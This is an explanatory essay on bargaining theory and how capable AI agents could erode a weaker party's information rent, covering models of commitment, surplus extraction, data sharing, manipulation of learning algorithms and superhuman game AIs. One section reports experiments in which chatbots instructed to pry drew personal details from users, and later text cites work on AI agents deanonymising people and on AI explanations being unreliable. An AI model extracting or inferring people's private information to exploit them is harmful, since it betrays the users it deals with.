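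The seller sees only whether a sale has happened. After a first round without one, the chance that the buyer has a high value drops to one in six. If the seller scrapped the contract, it would lose the buyer's report, and its best option would be to charge 4. Keeping the contract is worth 4.04, so the seller keeps it. Over the whole game, the seller expects 4.24 and the buyer 2.88, and these figures do not change as the discount factor approaches 1.

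An agent that can bind itself in code could therefore gain even if its owner keeps an off switch. Brzustowski and colleagues noted in 2021 that 12 of the 15 most popular decentralised finance protocols had "admin keys", which give the issuer this kind of control. The scheme also raises the seller's profit only if the seller cannot read the buyer's report. A seller who could read it would charge 10 in the next round, so the buyer would no longer answer honestly. Brzustowski and colleagues suggest encrypting the report and leaving the decryption key with the buyer.

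The proof shows only that the seller earns at least 4.24 in its best equilibrium, and the seller could earn less in others. Brzustowski and colleagues also built a contract that earns the seller significantly more than 4.24, but they do not know which contract is best, so the buyer's share could be well below 2.88. They consider only two possible values and could not determine whether a richer set of contracts would help or hurt the seller. Earlier work by Laura Doval and Vasiliki Skreta shows that the price collapses again if contracts last only one round and the seller learns what they reveal.

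### What patience is worth

Patience can decide the division even when nobody has a secret. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, has two parties take turns to propose a split until one accepts. If their discount factors are d₁ and d₂, the first proposer gets

(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

Suppose the manufacturer's factor is 0.99 and the pump-seal firm's is 0.90. Let x be the manufacturer's share when it proposes, and y the firm's share when it proposes. The manufacturer has to offer the firm what waiting a round is worth to it, 0.90y, so x = 1 − 0.90y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − 0.99x. Solving these gives x = 0.1/0.109, or about 92%. If the manufacturer goes first, the firm gets about $3,300 of the $40,000 surplus. Going first would raise the firm's share only from 8% to 9%.

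The firm could gain more by becoming better able to wait. With a credit line that raised its discount factor to 0.98, it would get 33% when the manufacturer proposed first. The discount factors are the principals' own, even when AI agents negotiate for them.

Rubinstein also considers parties who pay a fixed cost for every round of negotiation. If the first proposer has the lower cost, it gets the whole surplus, however small the difference. If it has the higher cost, it gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost of one round. Taken literally, this result implies that software that negotiates for a few cents a round would leave almost nothing to a manager who gives up an afternoon.

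People do not behave quite like this. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, found that the outcome depended on learning and fairness as well as rational calculation. Its best-fitting model included a tendency to refuse unequal offers.

### Dealing with the same party again

A party that trades repeatedly reveals its private information through the offers it accepts. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, study a buyer and seller who cannot commit to not exploiting what they learn from their dealings. Economists call the result the ratchet effect, because each concession sets the starting point for the next demand.

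Suppose someone rents a good for three years, values it at either 10 or 4 a year, and values later years almost as much as the first. If a high-value renter reveals its type in the first year, the seller will charge it 10 in each of the next two. If it instead refuses the first-year offer and passes for a low-value renter, it will pay 4 in each of those years and gain 12 in total. To make revealing worthwhile, the seller would have to offer a gain of 12 in the first year, which means paying the renter 2 to take the good. But a low-value renter would accept that offer too and stop renting after the first year, so no first-year price separates the two types completely.

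Laffont and Tirole (1988) found the same obstacle when a principal sets incentives for an agent of unknown ability. No first-period scheme gets every agent to reveal its ability, and many agents of different ability act alike. A pump-seal firm that fears worse terms in its next contract if it looks efficient may turn down a profitable order or put off repairs that would lower its costs.

Hart and Tirole also consider a long-term contract that the parties can later renegotiate, and find that the best such contract closely resembles the Coase outcome. In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014), a seller who can credibly promise never to raise the price after a purchase does considerably better than one who can promise nothing, although the outcome still fits Coase's conjecture. With additional outside enforcement, the seller earns at least 69% of the best possible revenue.

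Buyers can manipulate a seller that learns from them, even when the seller commits fully to its pricing rule. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, start from online advertising, where many auctions have one bidder and the seller's minimum price decides what that bidder pays. An ordinary learning algorithm tries different prices and settles on those that earned most. A shrewd buyer rejects everything above a very low price until the algorithm settles on low prices, so the buyer benefits sooner when the algorithm learns faster.

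Amin and colleagues measure the seller's loss against what it would earn if it knew the distribution of the buyer's values and the buyer answered honestly. If the buyer discounts the future enough, the average loss per round can shrink to zero. The seller can achieve this by starting with a high price, cutting it slightly after each refusal and never raising it. It can also test prices for so many rounds that lying throughout the tests costs the buyer more than it gains afterwards. But if the buyer does not discount the future, the seller loses at least one-twelfth of the highest possible value per round against some buyers, whatever algorithm it uses. The seller could still learn the buyer's values by posting random prices, but it could not profit from knowing them, because the buyer would behave differently once its responses affected the prices.

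This protection depends on three conditions. First, the buyer has to work out the best response to a published algorithm, which a person may not be able to do without an agent of their own. Second, the buyer has to be patient, and Amin and colleagues observe that advertisers are usually far less willing to wait than the sites selling them space. Third, the same buyer has to keep coming back. Buyers who appear only once have no reason to mislead the seller, and a seller that deals with thousands of small parties can learn from all of them.

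### Can the weaker party refuse to budge?

The weaker side can also commit. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer may gain power by giving up the freedom to retreat. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and no more than $10,000 to anyone else. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000 for the house. Buying it for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so he would be better off walking away. If the seller learns of the bet in time, the seller's best choice is to accept $16,000.

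This tactic may work better against a more capable opponent, because it relies on the opponent understanding the bet rather than being fooled. The opponent must learn of the bet, confirm that it is enforceable and work out what it implies. But a more capable opponent will also be quicker to notice that the third party is a relative of the buyer who might not enforce the bet, or to propose a deal that pays the third party to cancel it. The opponent may also have committed itself first, in which case the buyer's pledge only ensures that there is no sale. And an agent that handles thousands of deals has a reason to refuse every buyer who makes such a pledge, since giving in to one would encourage others. The pump-seal firm negotiates too few contracts to build that kind of reputation.

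A party that cannot commit might still gain if the other side thinks it may be stubborn. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000) assume that each side has a small chance of being a type that demands a fixed share and never accepts less. An ordinary bargainer can imitate this type, and the longer it holds out, the more convincing it becomes.

Suppose the firm and the manufacturer each demand 60% of the surplus, so that giving in means settling for 40%. If they are equally patient, and the chance of real stubbornness is 2% for the firm and 1% for the manufacturer, the manufacturer gives in immediately half the time. A slightly stronger reputation for stubbornness therefore helps the firm a lot. If both chances are 1% but the firm is ten times as impatient, the firm gives in immediately 98% of the time. This is because an impatient firm will hold out only if it expects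 the manufacturer to give in soon, and when that doesn't happen, it quickly becomes convinced that the manufacturer never will. The firm would need a 63% chance of being truly stubborn to be on equal terms. Abreu and Gul show that as stubborn types become very rare on both sides, the division depends on relative patience, much as in Rubinstein's model.

In Abreu and Gul's model, the manufacturer knows the odds but gives in because it cannot tell which kind of firm it faces. An agent that could tell would defeat the bluff. If bank records and past deals showed that the firm always settles when cash runs short, its reputation would give it no advantage. If they instead showed that the owner had twice closed a production line rather than accept a price he thought insulting, the agent would do best to pay what he asked, as long as the order was still worth having.

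## Can a more capable agent work out what is hidden?

An agent can take most of a buyer's rent without being certain of the buyer's value. In the earlier example, the good is worth 10 to the buyer with probability 0.3 and 4 otherwise, the seller charges 4, and the buyer expects to gain 1.8. Suppose the seller's agent now uses the buyer's browsing history, or the wording of an enquiry, to classify the buyer as high-value or low-value, and is right with probability q whichever type the buyer is.

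When the agent classifies a buyer as high-value, the chance that the buyer really is rises from 0.3 to

0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7(1 − q)).

The denominator covers everyone the agent classifies as high-value, including the low-value buyers it misclassifies. The seller earns more by charging these buyers 10 instead of 4 only if the chance that one of them is actually high-value exceeds 0.4. Multiplying out gives 0.46q > 0.28, so the agent must be right more than about 61% of the time. At lower accuracy, the seller charges everyone 4 however the agent classifies them, and the rent stays at 1.8.

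Above 61% accuracy, the seller charges 10 to buyers classified as high-value and 4 to the rest. A high-value buyer then gains only if the agent misclassifies them, so the rent is 1.8 times the error rate. Low-value buyers whom the agent misclassifies refuse to pay 10 and go without the good.

| How often the agent is right | Seller | Buyer | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 61% | 4.01 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
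| 75% | 4.65 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 5.34 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 5.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

When the agent is 61% accurate, buyers lose more than half of their rent but the seller gains almost nothing, because the extra money from high-value buyers barely makes up for the sales lost when the agent misreads low-value buyers. The seller gains much more only if the agent is more accurate.

Clues that are useless alone can matter together. The seller ignores a single clue that is right 60% of the time. But if two such clues, independent of each other, both point to a high value, the chance of a high value is 49%, and the seller charges 10. So a party that judges each disclosure separately may find them all harmless and still lose its rent.

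Errors can also help buyers who would otherwise gain nothing. When the chance of a high value is 0.6, a seller without any clues charges 10 and the buyer gains nothing. If an agent classifies buyers correctly 75% of the time, the seller charges 4 to anyone the agent classifies as low-value, including a quarter of the high-value buyers. The buyer's expected gain rises to 0.9.

### How secrets leak without theft

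What one person knows is often evidence about what another person knows. Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, consider bidders who have information about each other that the seller lacks. They show that by attaching side bets to the sale, the seller can often earn as much on average as if it knew what every bidder would pay.

Suppose the buyer in the example has a competitor who will also report a value. The competitor's value is high with probability 0.8 if the buyer's is high, and 0.2 if the buyer's is low. The seller charges 10 to a buyer who reports a high value. A buyer who reports a low value pays 4 but must also accept a bet, which pays the buyer 2 if the competitor reports a low value and costs the buyer 8 if the competitor reports a high one. An honest low-value buyer breaks even on the bet on average. A high-value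 buyer who reported a low value would save 6 on the price but expect to lose 6 on the bet, so the buyer gains nothing by lying. The seller therefore collects the whole surplus of 5.8 without guessing the buyer's type.

The bets must grow as the connection between the two values weakens. If the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the buyer would have to win 27 or lose 33 on the bet, for a good that may be worth only 4. Few people would accept such terms, and some could not pay if they lost. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, cites Robert's earlier proof that full extraction fails if bidders dislike risk or can lose only a limited amount. Amarante adds that it also fails in auctions where payments depend on the bids alone, as in the most popular kinds. The seller must also know the probabilities precisely. If an honest low-value buyer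 would win the larger bet 54% of the time instead of 55%, that buyer would expect to lose 0.6 and stay away.

The bet also depends on high-value and low-value buyers having different expectations about the competitor. If two buyers have the same expectations but value the good differently, no bet can separate them. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that full extraction typically fails once a model allows for such buyers. An AI agent could estimate the correlations and compute the bets better than any human seller, but that would not give a small supplier the money to cover a large loss or make the supplier willing to gamble.

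Correlation is more dangerous when the other people hand over their data. In *Too Much Data* (2022), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues study platforms that buy users' personal data, which also reveals something about other people. Once others have leaked a person's information, that person has less reason to protect it and will sell it for less.

Suppose two buyers must decide whether to share their purchase records before they know what the good will be worth to them. Each expects a rent of 1.8. Either buyer's records would reveal that buyer's own value exactly and the other's with 80% accuracy. The seller pays the first buyer slightly more than 1.8 for their records. The second buyer's rent then falls to 0.36, a fifth of what it was, even though they have shared nothing. The seller can now get the second buyer's records for slightly more than 0.36. In total, the seller spends about 2.2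 and gains 3.6.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Under some conditions, people would be better off if nobody could trade data. They also propose having a mediator handle the sharing. A pump-seal firm has the same problem if its competitors let the manufacturer's agent see their energy bills and invoices. Its own costs are probably similar to theirs, and it had no say in their decision to share.

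Silence can also reveal information when holders could prove what they know, through a process called unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. Suppose a supplier's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the supplier can show a certificate but cannot forge one. If nobody showed a certificate, a buyer would assume an average quality of 3, so a supplier with a 5 would rather show its certificate. The buyer would then assume that silent suppliers have a quality of 4 at most and 2.5 on average, so a supplier with a 4 would show its certificate too. The same reasoning applies to 3 and then to 2, until only suppliers with a 1 stay silent. The buyer then knows every supplier's quality without having to guess or spy.

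People do not reason this far. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the argument in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), in which senders could reveal or withhold a number and receivers had to guess it. Senders revealed good numbers and withheld poor ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses, so withholding poor numbers benefited senders. An agent that handles thousands of negotiations gets a great deal of feedback, so a small firm that has always got away with saying nothing to human buyers should not expect the same from such an agent.

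As Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985, the holder is better protected when the other side really doubts whether they have any evidence. If half of all suppliers in the example have no certificate, those whose certificates show a 1 or a 2 can stay silent, and a buyer will assume that silent suppliers have an average quality of about 2.6. They lose that protection if the buyer's agent can find out who has been inspected.

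### What models can infer from words and answers

Several recent experiments measure how much AI models can learn about a person from ordinary text. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) closely resembles sending an agent to market. Anthropic employees in six offices brought in books to give away, told the model Claude in a five-minute chat what they liked to read, and let an agent trade for them. They also ranked ten books themselves. An agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their people, not because they traded badly.

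That 61% measures whether a person prefers one book to another. Such a preference is little help in estimating how much they would pay for either, so the figure doesn't apply to the threshold in the buyer example. These people also wanted their agent to know their tastes. The result still suggests that trading skill does not make up for missing information about a person, at least after such a short chat.

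Identity is easier to recover than taste if the person has written enough. A firm might ask for a quote under another name so that a supplier cannot look up what the firm paid last time. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested such anonymity by giving models a single text and asking who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor who wrote each one had ever been public. When the model also received the conference's published list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. It identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

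The model's success depended on how much of a person's writing it had probably seen in training. It was right in all five runs for 93% of comments by the Reddit users most familiar to it, and for 0.4% of comments by unfamiliar users. A seal maker who has never posted anything online is fairly safe from this method. On public texts, the model was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence. A seller could therefore act on those answers and ignore the rest, which makes the model more useful than its average accuracy suggests.

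An agent that can search the web needs less prior knowledge of the person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and links from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News and asked AI agents to identify them. The agents identified 226 users and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1–4 per profile. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so people who try to stay anonymous would probably be harder to find. In a test on partly redacted interviews with scientists, an agent correctly identified 9 out of 33, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. Lermen and colleagues argue that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator, but more cheaply. A large buyer can now afford to investigate all its suppliers, not just the important ones.

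A person's name can lead to records, but it does not reveal what that person would pay. Models can infer many facts that bear on that price. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guess was right for 80.4% of demographic and socioeconomic attributes and 74.6% of mental health attributes. But income relative to the poverty line, which a seller would particularly want to know, came up so rarely that the experiment reveals little about how well models infer it.

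Other researchers build "digital twins", models that predict a person's new answers from their past ones. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, using the survey data as a stand-in for the customer data that companies already hold. The best twins scored 78.8% on 183 questions they had not seen. The score measures closeness, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person said 5 still gets 83% for that question.

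A model can score well on this measure without knowing anything about the individual. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a test by Peng and colleagues on American data, in which twins scored 74.8% with a full personal profile, 74.6% with only fourteen demographic facts, and 73.4% with no information. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise finds that models asked to predict personality from text often stay close to the population average. In the buyer example, the seller already knows the average, which is that 30% of buyers have a high value, so only information that sets this buyer apart from the others can change the price.

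Models predict a person's answers more accurately when they have richer information about that person. Park and colleagues gave models two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The models predicted answers to a general social survey 83% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, compared with 74% for models that had only demographics. On economic games, which are closer to bargaining, the figure for the models given interviews was 66%. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that accuracy kept rising as they added more of a person's past answers, though by less and less. They used open-weight models, which were weaker than the leading commercial ones, so a company could probably now do better with the same data.

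Negotiation adds a further difficulty, because the other side may be bluffing. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) combines a party's offers with its statements to estimate which issues it cares about most. The method assumes that people speak sincerely, and it does not yet estimate reservation prices. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests that harder task with 13 AI negotiators against simulated opponents whose reservation price, urgency and bargaining stance are hidden. The opponent's language reflects its true stance in some versions but not in others. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how well they judged the opponent and how much of the surplus they obtained.

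The strongest evidence on reservation prices is still Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment, but the estimates closely matched the shopper's true maximum only when the shopper's agent had no confidentiality instructions.

### Asking instead of guessing

An agent may not need to infer private information, because people may disclose it in conversation. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of twelve chatbots. Some were ordinary assistants, and the others were instructed to collect personal details. Of the latter, one version asked directly, another first gave useful help, and a third offered sympathy and short stories about other people's experiences. More than 90% of the people who talked to the chatbots instructed to collect personal data disclosed some. Only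 24% did so on a form that asked for it openly in exchange for a more personal chat.

The sympathetic chatbot collected less information than the other two prying versions, the direct and the helpful one, but people felt it was less of a risk to their privacy and trusted it as much as an ordinary assistant. They also lied to it less. Of the 40 people whose false answers the researchers could verify, 33 had talked to the direct or helpful version and four to the sympathetic one. Fewer but more reliable answers may be more useful to someone who wants to set a price.

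These people had no deal at stake, and they mostly gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health. A supplier negotiating a price has more reason to be careful. But the chatbots ran on open models that are weak by current standards, and written instructions were enough to make them pry.

### From inference to prices

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra measured how much such inferences are worth to a real seller. They worked with ZipRecruiter, which charges employers to advertise jobs online and had been charging new customers $99 a month. They first offered customers random prices between $19 and $399, then used the details each customer gave at signup to predict, with machine learning, how it would respond to a price. They tested prices based on these predictions on new customers.

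Charging everyone the most profitable single price raised expected profit by 55%, and personal prices raised it by another 19%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning about overall demand, which no individual customer could have prevented by withholding information. Customers as a group lost from personal pricing, although over 60% of them paid less than they would have under the most profitable single price. That comparison excludes the original price of $99, which was far below what the company could profitably charge. Many customers had saved more because the company didn't understand overall demand than because it didn't know what they individually would pay.

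The customers' answers to a few sign-up questions were a crude basis for prediction, and a current AI agent would have much more information. But in Dubé and Misra's simulations, customers' surplus sometimes rises and sometimes falls as the seller's information becomes more detailed. This fits the buyer example, where some errors helped buyers and others only wasted trades.

### Controlled disclosure and disguise

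Buyers can do better if they choose what to reveal. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (S. Nageeb Ali, Greg Lewis and Shoshana Vasserman, 2023) studies consumers who can prove facts about themselves to a seller. If a monopolist's customers can only reveal everything or nothing, the choice may not benefit them, because of unravelling. They can gain if they can prove that the most they would pay lies within a range.

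Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that the seller would charge everyone 1/2. Now let each buyer prove that their value lies between 1/2 and 1, between 1/4 and 1/2, between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on. The seller earns most by charging buyers in each range its lowest value. Buyers above 1/2 still pay 1/2, while those between 1/4 and 1/2, who previously went without, now pay 1/4. Every buyer gets the good. The average gain to buyers rises from 1/8 to 1/6, and the seller's profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. When sellers compete, even a choice between revealing everything and revealing nothing can help buyers, since they can use it to make sellers undercut each other.

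Proving that a value lies within a range works only if the range is all the seller learns. A buyer who proves a value between 1/2 and 1, in a message whose wording suggests 0.9, is likely to pay close to 0.9. The buyer would need to send the proof in a form that reveals nothing else, and the seller's agent would need to have no other source of information about the value.

When buyers can disguise how much they value a good, sellers may have their own reason to limit their use of buyers' data. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) models a seller who can track signals of a buyer's value, such as earlier purchases. A high-value buyer can send the low-value signal, but only at some sacrifice, such as buying a cheaper water bottle than they would like.

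In the example with a 0.3 chance of a high value, suppose a disguise costs the buyer 1.5. If the seller always tracks, every high-value buyer pays for the disguise and saves 6 on the price. The seller then learns nothing from the signals and charges everyone 4. The seller does better by promising to look at the signals only a quarter of the time. A high-value buyer who behaves naturally then saves 6 three times out of four, or 4.5 on average, the same as the net gain from a disguise. No buyer gains by hiding, the seller's expected profit rises from 4 to 4.45, and the buyer's expected rent is 1.35.

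The promise has to be credible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest that a data broker could publish how often each seller asks for information, and they show that a reputation built on past prices can replace a formal commitment. A seller that meets each buyer only once, and whose past prices nobody can see, has no such reason to restrain itself.

The buyer's expected rent depends on the cost of the disguise, c. When c is less than 6, the rent is 0.3 × (6 − c). At a cost of 4.5, the seller can look at the signals three-quarters of the time, and the rent falls to 0.45. A better seller's agent raises the cost by checking more signals, so the buyer must not only buy a cheap water bottle but also change where they shop, how they write and how quickly they reply. At a cost of 6 or more, a disguise is not worthwhile. The buyer's own agent can lower the cost by shopping in the same plain way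 for every client, rich or poor, but this makes it harder to ask about the features its client wants.

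## Can a party keep its secret and still lose to a better strategist?

A party gets an information rent when it responds sensibly to what it is offered. If a better strategist leads it into poor choices, it can lose that rent without revealing anything.

### Luring a buyer that learns

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it changes from round to round. Only the buyer knows the value, and a learning algorithm chooses the bids. Many standard algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they almost always choose the action that would have earned the most so far. They also have "no regret", meaning that over many rounds they do about as well on average as the best single action would have.

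In their example, scaled here to dollars and 1,200 rounds, the item's value to the buyer in each round is $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4, for an average of $2. A fixed price of $1 would earn the seller $1,200 in total and leave the buyer the same amount. No other fixed price would earn the seller more.

The seller instead lets the buyer bid either high or zero. A zero bid wins nothing and costs nothing, while a high bid always wins, at a price the buyer learns only afterwards. That price is zero for the first 600 rounds and $4 for the rest. For each value the item might have, the algorithm keeps a running total of what bidding high would have earned.

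| Rounds | Price | When the item is worth $1 | When it is worth $2 | When it is worth $4 | Seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–600 | $0 | Bids high, total rises to $600 | Bids high, total rises to $1,200 | Bids high, total rises to $2,400 | $0 |
| 601–800 | $4 | Bids high, total falls to $0 | Bids high, total falls to $800 | Bids high, total stays at $2,400 | $800 |
| 801–1,200 | $4 | Bids zero | Bids high, total falls to $0 | Bids high, total stays at $2,400 | $800 |

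The seller earns $1,600 and the buyer keeps $600. When the item is worth $2, the buyer first gets it free and then overpays until the earlier gains are gone. The algorithm still has no regret, because always bidding zero would also have earned nothing.

With more bids on offer and carefully timed bargains, the seller can take nearly everything. Braverman and colleagues prove that against any mean-based buyer, the seller can earn at least

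(1 − ε)VT − o(T),

where T is the number of rounds, V is the item's average value, ε is as small as the seller likes, and o(T) is a term that becomes negligible compared with T. If the buyer's value in the earlier example, with its 0.3 chance of a high value, were drawn afresh each round, the seller's average revenue would rise from 4 to almost 5.8, and the buyer's rent would nearly disappear. The seller does not infer anything to achieve this. It sets the whole schedule in advance, and the same schedule works whatever the distribution of values.

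This scheme requires the buyer to consider bids above the item's value. If the buyer never does, the seller can still gain by lowering its minimum price over time. In the dollar example, the seller could accept $2 from the start and $1 only after round 400. When the item is worth $4, the algorithm keeps bidding $2 to the end, because that bid did well in the early rounds. The seller earns $1,400.

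A person would probably notice the overpayment and stop, though Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer who doesn't know the schedule cannot tell whether the expensive rounds are an anomaly or the new norm. They also cite evidence that bidding for advertisements on Bing is largely consistent with no-regret learning. But an algorithm can have no regret without being mean-based, so this evidence does not prove that those advertisers could be exploited the same way.

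### Learning without being led

The buyer can fix this by comparing its results with what it would have earned by bidding as it does at lower values. In the dollar example, the buyer stops bidding high after round 800 when the item is worth $1. If it had also stopped at that point when the item was worth $2, its running total for that value would have ended at $800 instead of zero. Braverman and colleagues' improved algorithm adds "act as if the value were lower" to the options it learns about. The buyer then stops overpaying soon after round 800, and the seller earns about $1,200, no more than from a fixed price.

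They prove that this limit holds in general. A buyer that would have gained nothing by acting like a lower-value buyer is in the same position as one with no reason to misreport its value. The limits on truthful mechanisms therefore apply, and the seller can earn no more on average than it would with the best fixed price. The algorithm restores only the rent that a fixed price would leave the buyer, which may be nothing.

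Later work makes this protection easier to obtain. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) shows that any no-regret algorithm can be made safe in repeated auctions of a single item. The algorithm learns how often to make each possible bid and assigns the higher bids to the higher values, instead of learning separately what to bid at each value. If all bidders do this, the seller's average revenue can exceed that of the best truthful auction only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. This holds even if the seller changes the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bidder who bids zero pays nothing.

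Other dealings need a different test, called swap regret, which checks whether the learner would have done better with another action in the rounds where it took a given one. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why this helps. When the learner switches to a new action, it judges that action on fresh results, so old bargains no longer count in the new action's favour. The ordinary version of the test is not enough when parties have private information. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger version and the first efficient algorithm that resists manipulation in a broad class of two-party games, including auctions and bargaining.

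Learning algorithms that are each safe from manipulation may still be manipulated as a group. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider small sellers whose separate algorithms face the owner of an online marketplace. Even if each algorithm passes the swap-regret test, the owner may profit by steering them jointly. Some algorithms prevent this, but in every round they have to solve a problem believed to be intractable in general. Sellers could avoid this difficulty by sharing secret random numbers, but they may not trust each other, and regulators often restrict what competitors can share.

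Exploiters also face computational limits. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that in general games no efficient method can find a nearly optimal strategy against one standard learning algorithm, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This gives a buyer little protection, because efficient methods exist for auctions and contracts, and an exploiter can profit from a strategy that is far from optimal.

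### What superhuman game players show

In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a no-regret learner secures, on average, about what it could guarantee against a perfect opponent. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows how a strategist in these games can extract roughly the most that the learner's regret allows, but with a well-chosen learning rate, the amount per round shrinks toward zero as the rounds add up. Regret-based techniques helped AI systems master poker between 2017 and 2019.

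The board game Stratego hides far more information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, whereas a Texas hold'em player has one of only 1,326 possible hands. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego AI that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, and won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

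Ataraxos learned by playing against itself, and one of its networks used those games to learn how to guess hidden pieces from the moves so far. It did not study Niemeijer or adapt to him, though he could adapt to it over three weeks. Niemeijer lost most of the games even though he kept his starting arrangement secret in every one.

AIs have also reached superhuman play in other games with hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes an AI that runs on ordinary consumer hardware and outplays people at a form of chess where players see only part of the board. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the strategy game's two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

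Bargaining differs from these games because either side can refuse a deal. Niemeijer could not leave the board with a guaranteed draw, but a pump-seal firm with costs of $60,000 can reject any price below that and lose nothing, however well the manufacturer's agent negotiates. Refusal keeps the firm from selling below cost, but it does not protect the firm's information rent. It also works only if the firm can recognise a bad deal. The learning buyer could have refused by bidding zero in every round, but did not.

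The games also have fixed rules and a clear winner, so an AI can practise on millions of exact copies. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work where people can build fast, accurate simulators. No simulator will exactly reproduce how a particular family weighs losing an order against being insulted, although a large buyer with thousands of past negotiations could build a rough one.

### When one side cannot follow the other's reasoning

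In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) proposes that skill might create a deeper gap between parties than private information does. In the usual models, one party knows a fact that the other does not, but both could describe the situation in the same terms. Under "asymmetric understanding", one party can reliably predict how the other will respond, but the other systematically misreads it. An AI agent might act on concepts and causal links that its human counterpart cannot translate or audit.

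His example is a move that the AI system AlphaGo made in the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators first took it for a mistake. Lee knew the rules and could see every stone, so nothing was hidden from him, but he and the commentators lacked a way of seeing the board that made sense of the move. Once experts worked out its logic, the asymmetry disappeared.

The pump-seal firm could be in Lee's position. Suppose the agent offers $78,000 for the order, with rebates for late delivery, an option to repeat the order, and a price that varies with energy costs. The agent may have worked out that a low-cost firm will probably end up with $61,000. The firm's cost is still secret, but the firm cannot tell what it is accepting. Asking the agent to explain its offer may not help, because Brunnermeier observes that an AI's explanations of its own decisions are cheap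 talk: it has no incentive to make them accurate.

He calls his policy proposals speculative, and the effect he warns about has not yet been measured. He also notes that people keep tacit, local and private knowledge that training data may lack. A party does not always need to understand its opponent, either. If the agent offers a flat $78,000 on delivery, the firm only needs to know its own cost. The danger grows as the deal becomes longer and more complicated, which is a reason to insist on simple terms.

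### Rules that make skill matter less

A posted price can be bad for the buyer, but it is easy to respond to if the seller shows it first. In the luring example, a buyer who saw each price before bidding could refuse to pay more than the item was worth. The buyer would then keep $1,200, and the seller would earn only $600 from its schedule, so the seller would do better to return to a fixed price.

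Auctions can be made nearly as simple. In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the good at 10 cannot lower the price by bidding 8, but might lose the good to someone who bids 9. Bidding 12 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12, and then the bidder pays more than the good is worth to them. The auction is therefore strategy-proof, meaning that bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do.

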